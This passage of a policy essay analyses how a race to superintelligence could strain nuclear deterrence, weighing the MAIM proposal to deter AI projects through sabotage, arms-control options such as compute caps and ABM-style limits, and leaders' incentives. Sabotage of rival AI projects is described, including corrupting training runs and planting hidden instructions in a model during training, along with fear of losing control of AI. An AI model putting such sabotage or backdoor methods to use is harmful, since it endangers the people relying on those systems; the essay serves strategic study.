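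Mueller gives several reasons why China might not attack even if it were behind. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early research, then steal the results and put them to use faster. An attack would disrupt that research. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, adds that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to risk a war over it.

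This puts anyone who warns governments about powerful AI in an awkward position. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether to tell policymakers fully how much AI could change or mostly avoid the subject, since the leaders who believe in its power are the most likely to attack. Keeping quiet seems unlikely to work for long, because AI companies advertise the same expectations to investors. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose helping the United States withstand the transition, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the numerical example, success would raise the value assigned to falling behind, making a desperate attack less attractive.

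### Larger arsenals and quicker launches

A frightened government has many options short of attacking. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. The precautions states take beforehand could make such a crisis safer or more dangerous.

Building more weapons is probably the safest precaution. In the earlier example of a first strike on 300 warheads, the attacker had a 22 per cent chance of escaping all retaliation. Against 600 warheads, with the same defences and independent failures, that chance falls to 5 per cent. But the rival cannot be sure that the new warheads are only for retaliation, and may build more of its own.

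Launch on warning is quicker to adopt, and it protects silo missiles without the state having to build more. Pentagon reports since 2021 have described China as moving towards it. But a state might launch in response to a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. If one such alarm occurred every ten years and leaders had a 1 per cent chance of believing it and launching, the chance of an accidental war over 30 years would be about 3 per cent. If fear of a rival's AI made them five times as likely to launch, it would be about 14 per cent.

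A state might also let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American president has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, so far as the public knows, and that a government worried about assassination by AI-guided drones might share that authority. If 20 commanders each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of launching without good reason, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be 18 per cent. Goldstein and Salib also describe "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them, so a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war.

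New delivery systems can avoid some of these problems but create others. Fearon suggests that a state worried about its missiles could hide nuclear weapons in the oceans, in remote orbits or inside its rival's territory. A hidden weapon does not have to launch within minutes, so its owner can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But its discovery in peacetime could cause a crisis. Weapons without crews are also more prone to accidents, because nobody aboard can question a bad order or notice a fault. In 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

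The safest of these precautions, such as building silos, submarines and new warheads, take years, while a government can change its launch procedures in weeks. A government that thought a rival's AI was likely to threaten its deterrent within a year or two would have little choice but to rely on quicker launches and wider delegation of launch authority.

### How much of the build-up is a reaction to missile defence?

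China and Russia offer the best recent evidence of how states respond to fears about their deterrents, although neither was responding mainly to AI. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020. The purposes of this buildup are easier to infer from the kinds of weapons China is building than from its official statements.

Silos help missiles survive a first strike but don't help them get past interceptors. Manoeuvring gliders and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth are better at evading missile defence, and China tested a combination of the two in 2021. More warheads help with both problems, but they might also serve ambitions that have little to do with fear, such as great-power status or more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan. President Trump's Golden Dome plan cannot have prompted the new silo fields, because outside analysts found them in 2021, four years before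 he ordered it, but earlier American defences may have.

Missile defence is a clearer motive in Russia's case. Fearon writes that concern about missile defence and America's withdrawal from the treaty limiting it appears to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. President Putin described Poseidon and the Burevestnik cruise missile as answers to American defences when he presented them in 2018. That was partly propaganda, but both weapons do avoid interceptors designed for use in space. Much of the rest of Russia's modernisation replaces ageing Soviet missiles, which Russia would have had to replace anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests another motive, which is that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

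Russia had plenty of time to respond. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Putin announced the new weapons 16 years later. American defences still could not stop a large Russian attack, so the delay did Russia little harm. A state facing a rapid AI breakthrough might have less time.

### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives the race to AGI, the winner will not rule the world, because its rivals can still threaten it with destruction. If deterrence does not survive, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, and if they fail, the threat that has discouraged war between the great powers will be gone. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that a race greatly increases the risk of a great-power war if the assumptions behind it are true, namely that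 superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first.

This is a good argument against expecting victory to bring security, but it does not show that losing would be as good as winning. If deterrence were going to fail, a government might accept the shared danger and still prefer to be the side with working weapons. The argument is more persuasive as a reason for both sides to slow down together than for either to slow down alone.

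During the race, nobody would know which outcome to expect. A government might wrongly believe that its deterrent was about to fail, and respond by delegating launch authority or attacking a data centre. That could cause a crisis or a war even if no rival had gained the dominance it feared. Fearon expects deterrence to survive, and concludes that states have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that a rival will get AGI first. If leaders shared his view, their calculations would be closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

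### Could uncertainty make states more cautious?

Horowitz makes the main case that the danger is exaggerated. He thinks governments might respond to uncertainty about AI by being more careful, whereas people who predict instability often assume that governments will take risks. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and then, often after accidents, too little. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

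The middle stage could keep the peace, because a government that distrusted its own AI would be unlikely to risk the country on the AI's list of submarine positions. Horowitz cites a survey from almost a decade ago that found similar distrust among troops on the ground, who preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones even when the two had identical capabilities. But distrust can also be dangerous, because leaders who ignored an AI that recognised missile launches sooner could miss the chance of more time to check a warning. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy AI before it is reliable.

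He acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet, and he writes about AI built for particular tasks, not AGI. His argument also applies better to the state that might attack than to the state that fears attack, because a government can doubt its own targeting software and still fear that its rival's works. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be the most dangerous time, because each side could misjudge the other. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Her co-author Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments careless about safety. Her proposal also depends on openness, and states that believe in a decisive advantage have the least reason to allow it.

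Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to hand dangerous nuclear tasks to AI. The United States is secure enough to keep people in charge of early warning, and has said it will keep them involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Less secure states such as North Korea and Pakistan would be more tempted to automate.

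## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI might try to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence if every state knew that its rivals would wreck the attempt. Rivals would have reason to do so because a state with superintelligence might dominate everyone else or, if it lost control of the system, endanger everyone, including its allies.

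### From espionage to missile strikes

Rivals would escalate in steps. They would spy on the project and then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could attack it openly, first with cyberweapons and finally by bombing its data centres. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal also allows for attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder measure is enough.

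Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make the arrangement more stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they considered threatening and how they would respond. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and avoid hardening them against sabotage. In time they would let rivals inspect the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, makes the weaker claim that it will become the default as governments recognize the danger. The weaker claim is easier to defend. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, states were not yet visibly using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Michael Mazarr of RAND later found in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither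 the United States nor China seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that spy agencies and cyber forces need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them. That is plausible, but such preparations deter a rival only if it knows about them.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it requires states to attack first, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on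 something they can verify.

For the threat to work, rivals must detect a dangerous project in time, agree on what would trigger sabotage, be able to stop the project, and believe that retaliation will stay limited.

### Could rivals see the project in time?

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test, held in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, by sampling the air. Five days after the test, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Chemists identified the dust as debris from a nuclear explosion and estimated when it had happened. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

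Recursive self-improvement would send no such evidence across a border. It could begin when a company used its existing chips for a new kind of work, inside a data centre that had been running for years. The building would look the same in satellite images and draw about the same amount of power. In 1949, air sampling detected the Soviet bomb only after it had worked. That was soon enough because the Soviet Union still needed years to build an arsenal, but a state that relied on MAIM would have to detect the project before it succeeded.

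In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Development also takes place at many companies and sites, and a government could spread false information to make its programme look backward. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

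Arnold thinks China has the easier job, because security at American AI companies is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that faces few limits on surveillance. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, but a published model does not show what its maker has kept back. For now, rivals can learn a lot from the American companies themselves, which reported in 2026 how much of their research was done by AI, though they could stop reporting this at any time.

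Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance that a rival has begun a dangerous project this year. A spy agency would detect such a project 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none. If the agency raises the alarm, the chance that it is right is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1),

or about 30 per cent. To be right nine times in ten, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to less than half a per cent. Arnold gives the example of a China that stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service and a United States that mistakes this for a race to superintelligence.

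Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about the source of the danger, but preparing sabotage and announcing that it is justified makes it easier for a government to act on a false alarm. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, and so attacks first.

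The time a rival has to respond depends on how quickly AI improves itself. If automated research runs at five times the ordinary pace, and the rival takes a month to notice, a month to make sure and a month to act, the leader will have made 15 months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace by then. If improvements compound with an r of 3, the leader could already be close to the physical limits of its chips. Abecassis reports that some people think self-improvement could happen too quickly for any response. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years.

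Oscar Delaney points out in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's review of the debate that slower AI progress does not always make deterrence easier. The rival may notice very fast progress too late, but if progress is slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to justify an attack. MAIM is therefore most useful at speeds between the two, and nobody knows whether AI progress will fall in that range.

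### What would cross the line?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because a state that has fully automated its research may have little left to do before it gains a decisive advantage. A company could also approach the line gradually, automating 90 per cent of its research, then 95, then 99, while a few employees still approved experiments. None of these steps would look like a reason for war. Strategists call this salami slicing, and the companies' own reports suggest that automation is arriving bit by bit.

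Governments could instead draw the line at a model's capabilities, whether or not anyone has used them. But a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too, so a rival would have to object to nearly every important new model. Developers also keep improving models after the main training and cannot predict the results well. A foreign government relying on spies would find the results even harder to predict.

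Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but the risk makes it more cautious.

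In both examples the offender knows what it is doing, and the victim soon knows too. A company that automates one more part of its research may not know whether it has started anything dangerous, and a foreign government may never find out. Hendrycks and Khoja would deal with this through continuing talks between governments. If talks failed, they argue, the rival would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far. They say elsewhere that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of losing the project deters anyway. But a rival that mistook the sabotage for an ordinary software fault would not learn where the line was.

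Abecassis prefers to draw the line earlier, such as at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Rivals could see these activities much more easily and would have longer to respond. But states would also give up, or at least delay, many harmless uses of AI.

### Could sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could easily disrupt today's leading AI projects. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. A powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

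Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips differ in design and belong to many operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread to every chip. In the war games Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' progress but never halted it, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

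Missiles could do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither country can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney writes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics and power grids across the United States and set its AI back by years. A government that did this could hardly expect a limited response.

Bombing a data centre does not delete a model if its owner has stored copies of the weights elsewhere. The attacker can still destroy chips, and without enough of them the copies could do little research, so the effect of an attack depends on how many chips survive. If the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power as China, it would still have 1.6 times as much as China after losing 90 per cent of its own. China would have to destroy about 94 per cent to make the two countries equal. The leading American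 project would use only some of the country's chips at first, but in an emergency the government could take over the rest.

Dispersing the chips would protect them further. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying any one site. If a project spreads its chips equally over ten sites instead of keeping them at one, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, its chance of losing them all falls from 80 per cent to about 11 per cent. On average two sites survive, and the project can continue slowly from its last saved copy.

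Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a determined state to train its models across many sites or in hardened underground data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and a rival state would have to choose between an act of war and doing nothing. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that a state could threaten an underground data centre during its construction, but the threat would then come before anyone could tell what the data centre was for.

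A delay might still be enough. In his estimate of MAIM's chances, Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American AI back by six months, which is close to China's measured lag. If an attack halts the leader's work for as long as its lead in time, and the leader does not halt the follower's work in return, the follower catches up, however large the capabilities gap has become. When the leader resumed from its saved copy, the two sides would be racing as equals, and both would know that automated research works.

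Stealing the AI's weights could narrow the gap without destroying anything, and MAIM's defender counts theft as a form of sabotage for that reason. Theft would help China less if China had too few chips to use the stolen model fully. It also wouldn't reduce the danger of someone losing control of the AI, since two states would then be running it.

Delaney describes a subtler method, in which China could plant hidden instructions in an American model during training, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military work. Copying the model would not help, because any hidden instructions would be copied too. A false claim would take China almost no effort, although American engineers might learn to ignore such claims if they repeatedly found nothing.

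The leading state could also use sabotage to keep its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash considered the more likely motive for an attack. A leader with 16 times as many chips as its rival could absorb a lot of damage and still hold the rival back. It could justify its sabotage as deterrence while securing the sole control of superintelligence that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### Would the threat persuade anyone to stop?

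A state that expected sabotage might still bid for superintelligence. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses much the same thing by halting its own AI programme as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple model shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let G be the value of succeeding, K the cost of the project, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and P any further punishment. If a state that succeeded could protect itself from punishment, then going ahead is worthwhile when

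(1 − q)G − qP > K.

Suppose success is worth 20 times the cost of the project. Without further punishment, sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the attempt. If the attackers also inflicted damage worth ten times the project's cost, a success rate of about 63 per cent would be enough. Punishment therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it means attacking targets other than the AI project, which Abecassis warns would be much more likely to escalate. If success meant permanent security or world dominance, it would be worth far more than 20 times the project's cost, and sabotage would have to be even more reliable.

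Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they do not stop the project. Threats could push a state towards slower methods that seem less dangerous to its rivals, and force it to divert money from research to protection. If the state continued despite repeated warnings, other governments would at least know its intentions. This goal is more modest and more plausible than preventing superintelligence.

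The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state could go further and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague threats can deter. If they are right, such warnings would also deter some of the cyberattacks on which MAIM relies.

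The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international opinion to shift towards their view as governments learn what superintelligence could do. At present, most governments treat training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Retaliation will depend on how the attacked state sees the sabotage, and that state will probably be the slowest to accept that its own project justified the attack.

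Starting with mild measures reduces this risk, but it takes time. If each of four steps took a month to carry out, assess and discuss, a leading AI project moving at five times the ordinary pace would make 15 months of ordinary progress before the attacker reached the last step. With faster self-improvement, the attacker would be under more pressure to skip the steps that gave both sides a chance to stop.

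A state's own nuclear weapons would discourage heavy retaliation for sabotage, as long as they could survive a first strike. A state with a secure second-strike capability could therefore sabotage a rival's AI project fairly safely, but it would also have less to fear from the rival's AI. A state that expected to lose that capability would have a much stronger reason to sabotage the project, and would want to act while its weapons could still deter retaliation.

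Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would impose the six-month delay, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and he notes that they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

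### Should AI projects stay easy to attack?

Under MAIM, governments would have to leave their most valuable technology exposed. Delaney suggests that its supporters should want AI companies to stop short of the strictest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But weaker security also helps criminals and terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from them. A state that left its systems open to a rival's spies could not be sure of keeping others out.

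Mazarr recommends almost the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each improves its intelligence gathering, keeps up with the other's progress, and hardens and disperses its data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across different fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, threats of sabotage would risk war for little benefit. But if progress is sudden, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret, heavily protected race would lead to panic.

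Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would then make the threat more precise. Abecassis thinks this reasoning is circular, because a state must be able to see inside its rival's projects before it can credibly threaten to attack the dangerous ones. A state could try to force inspections by threatening other targets, but he considers that close to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

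## What arms control could limit, and why states might agree or refuse

Governments that fear a rival's AI could negotiate limits instead of threatening sabotage. Some proposals would slow AI development so that no state gains a lead large enough to threaten another's deterrent. Others would leave AI unrestricted and protect each side's ability to retaliate, for example by limiting missile defences. States would give up far more by slowing AI, but limits on weapons may not hold if AI keeps improving the weapons.

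### A cap on training and a ban on research

One of the most detailed draft treaties is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using today's safe applications. They would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023. They would also ban more than 10^23 calculations of further training on an existing model, and monitor runs above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

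Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 calculations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the cap. The same cluster could perform 10^22 calculations in about 18 days.

A cap on computing power would not be enough, because algorithms improve. If their efficiency keeps tripling every year, in just over four years a developer could stay within the cap and produce a model that would need 100 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want governments to outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would cover automated AI research, but it is much harder to define than a limit on calculations, because much ordinary computer science makes AI more efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will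 for an agreement does not yet exist.

If each state kept its existing models but could not train better ones, the treaty would roughly freeze the present gap. The United States would keep its lead of about half a year but could not widen it. Older treaties differ on who may keep the weapons they restrict. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrows from both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member.

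Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed milder measures in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate globally. Anthropic has committed only to admitting evaluators, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Even an agreement that only slowed progress would help deterrence. If automated research ran at twice the ordinary pace instead of five times, a six-month lead would equal 12 months of ordinary progress instead of 30.

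### How the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked, and why it ended

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves open to each other's missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned interceptors based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads, so neither side had to build more missiles to be sure of getting through.

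The Soviet Union at first resisted limits on missile defences. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defences save lives and that the weapons to limit were offensive ones. By 1972 both governments had reasons to agree. The United States had the better defensive technology, but many scientists doubted that its Safeguard system would work, and in 1969 the system had survived in the Senate only by the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. In return for limiting its defences, the United States got a five-year freeze on Soviet missile launchers, whose numbers had been growing fast. The country that led in a technology therefore accepted a limit on it in exchange for a limit on its rival's area of strength.

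Each side checked the other mostly by satellite. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived this serious breach, which was discovered years before it could have mattered militarily.

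In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia had little to offer in return for keeping the treaty. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI treaty between near-equals, because the United States left once it was the stronger side and no longer needed the treaty.

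Russia had plenty of warning, because the first new American interceptors did not go into their silos until 2004, and there were few of them. An AI treaty with the same withdrawal clause would offer much less protection. If the country leading in AI could restart automated research at five times the ordinary pace, it could make what would ordinarily be 30 months of progress in the six months after leaving. The treaty would need a much longer notice period or, better, restrictions on hardware that a government could not quickly reverse.

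### Limits that would protect retaliation today

A limit on interceptors is still the most obvious way to protect a second strike, but limiting their number alone would not be enough. Suppose the United States were allowed 100 ground-based interceptors, more than twice as many as it has now, and one Russian submarine fired 64 warheads without decoys. At the present success rate of about 55 per cent, some 20 warheads would get through, so Russia could still retaliate. If AI raised the success rate to 95 per cent, only one or two would get through, and the same cap would nearly eliminate retaliation. Negotiators would have to set the cap low enough to preserve retaliation even if interceptors improved, or limit interceptor tests as well.

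Orbiting interceptors are easier to limit because so many are needed. By the American Physical Society's figures, 1,600 of them could engage one North Korean solid-fuel missile at a time if they fired automatically. A cap at that level would allow a thin defence against North Korea but leave it unable to engage most of a Chinese submarine's 12 missiles. Rivals could count the satellites but might disagree about which were interceptors. The cap would also save the leader money, because orbiting interceptors are the most expensive part of the system CBO priced.

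States could also agree not to hunt missile submarines in certain waters. Arms controllers proposed such sanctuaries during the Cold War, but the superpowers never adopted them. The owner of a sanctuary could partly police it by listening for intruders. The arrangement would suit China and Russia, which already keep missile submarines in defended seas near home. The American navy would dislike it because Chinese and Russian attack submarines also shelter in those seas, and the navy would want to find them in a conventional war. A sanctuary also would not prevent a state from finding submarines by running better software on data from satellites and distant microphones, and nobody could observe the state doing this.

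A ban on cyber operations against nuclear command would require states to give up little, but compliance would be almost impossible to check. Spying on a network and preparing to disable it look much the same to the victim, and a state might break into a shared military network without knowing that it carried nuclear orders. A ban could still make a government hesitate before an intrusion that would be embarrassing to explain, and would give the victim a recognised way to complain without raising its alert level. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set a precedent by barring each side from interfering with the satellites the other used for verification.

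Keeping launch decisions under human control makes accidental war less likely, but it does not help nuclear weapons survive an attack. The states most tempted to automate launch decisions are those that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, so they would find it hardest to promise human control.

### After New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. From 2011 it restricted each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, its pledge not to interfere with verification satellites lapsed too.

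Both countries can now load more warheads onto their existing missiles. This is the quickest way for a worried state to make each surviving submarine more dangerous, but it does not help submarines survive.

According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, President Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China. China has refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. A common limit would be awkward because if all three cut their stockpiles to China's 620 warheads, Russia and the United States would have to give up more than four-fifths of theirs, while a limit at their level would let China expand its arsenal six- or sevenfold. Inspections would also be riskier for China, since a small force depends more on hiding. If China feared that a rival's AI could locate its launchers, it would have even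 less reason to hand over data about them.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons. Neither he nor the declaration named a limit that anyone had offered to accept.

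### Why would the leader sign?

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale raises the most basic objection to an AI treaty. As long as the two sides are doing little to hurt each other's AI, a treaty that slows AI leaves the leader worse off with nothing in return. The follower wants strict rules, while the leader wants either no rules or narrow ones that preserve its lead.

He thinks this would change if the rivals began sabotaging each other in earnest. If sabotage and the precautions against it cut the leader's progress by 30 per cent, the leader could accept a treaty that slowed it by 20 per cent in return for an end to the sabotage, and still move faster than it had under sabotage. But the follower would have nothing to trade until it could do serious damage, so such a deal would reward it for building the ability to sabotage. Governments would also negotiate only after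 relations had become much worse.

The leader may have other reasons to sign. One is that it cannot be sure of staying ahead. Another is that racing could end in a disaster for both sides, either because someone loses control of an AI or because a frightened rival attacks. A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, a treaty that preserves the present balance at 60, and a shared disaster at 0. Let c be the chance of a disaster that the treaty would prevent, and p the government's chance of winning if there is no disaster. It should prefer the treaty if

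60 > (1 − c) × (100p + 20(1 − p)).

| Chance of a shared disaster from racing | How confident of winning a government must be to prefer racing |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | more than 58 per cent |
| 20 per cent | more than 69 per cent |
| 30 per cent | more than 82 per cent |
| 40 per cent | no level of confidence is enough |

Uncertainty alone can produce a deal if both governments judge their chances realistically, since they cannot both be more likely than not to win. But both may be optimistic. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, both will race when they see no danger of disaster and sign when they put that danger at 20 per cent. Pimpale is very unsure which country will lead by the 2030s. American officials sound surer. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China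 is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. A government 80 per cent sure of winning would sign only if it put the risk of disaster at about 29 per cent or more.

Fear of losing control is therefore the most powerful of these reasons, if leaders feel it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study that models the race as a series of games, finds that adding shared risks such as misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. Some people close to the technology are worried. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. The same month, Trump said the technology had some bad elements but called it "almost completely good". A president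 who believes that will rate the risk as fairly low, in the top half of the table.

Fear of a preventive attack gives the leading state less reason to agree to limits. RAND's researchers judged such a war unlikely. If the leading state put the probability at 3 per cent and saw no other danger, it would still prefer to race as long as its chance of winning was above 52 per cent. The fear would matter more if the trailing state had begun to prepare an attack, but the leading state can also respond to threats by speeding up.

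Pimpale's objection is much weaker against limits that protect the ability to retaliate. The leader would have to give up only the prospect of disarming its rival, which would be enormously expensive to pursue and might never work. It could keep its AI industry, its economic growth and its conventional weapons. It would also be safer, because a rival that trusts its own deterrent has less reason to launch on warning or bomb a data centre. A leader that wanted nuclear primacy above all would still refuse, but one that mainly wanted prosperity and safety could sign without any help from the follower.

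### Side payments and collateral

The follower could also offer the leader concessions in exchange for restraint. Pimpale suggests giving it access to minerals, farmland and energy, removing tariffs, and accepting a smaller share of any resources people eventually find in space. He warns that the leader's demands would look shocking, because it would bargain on the basis of the power it expected to have later.

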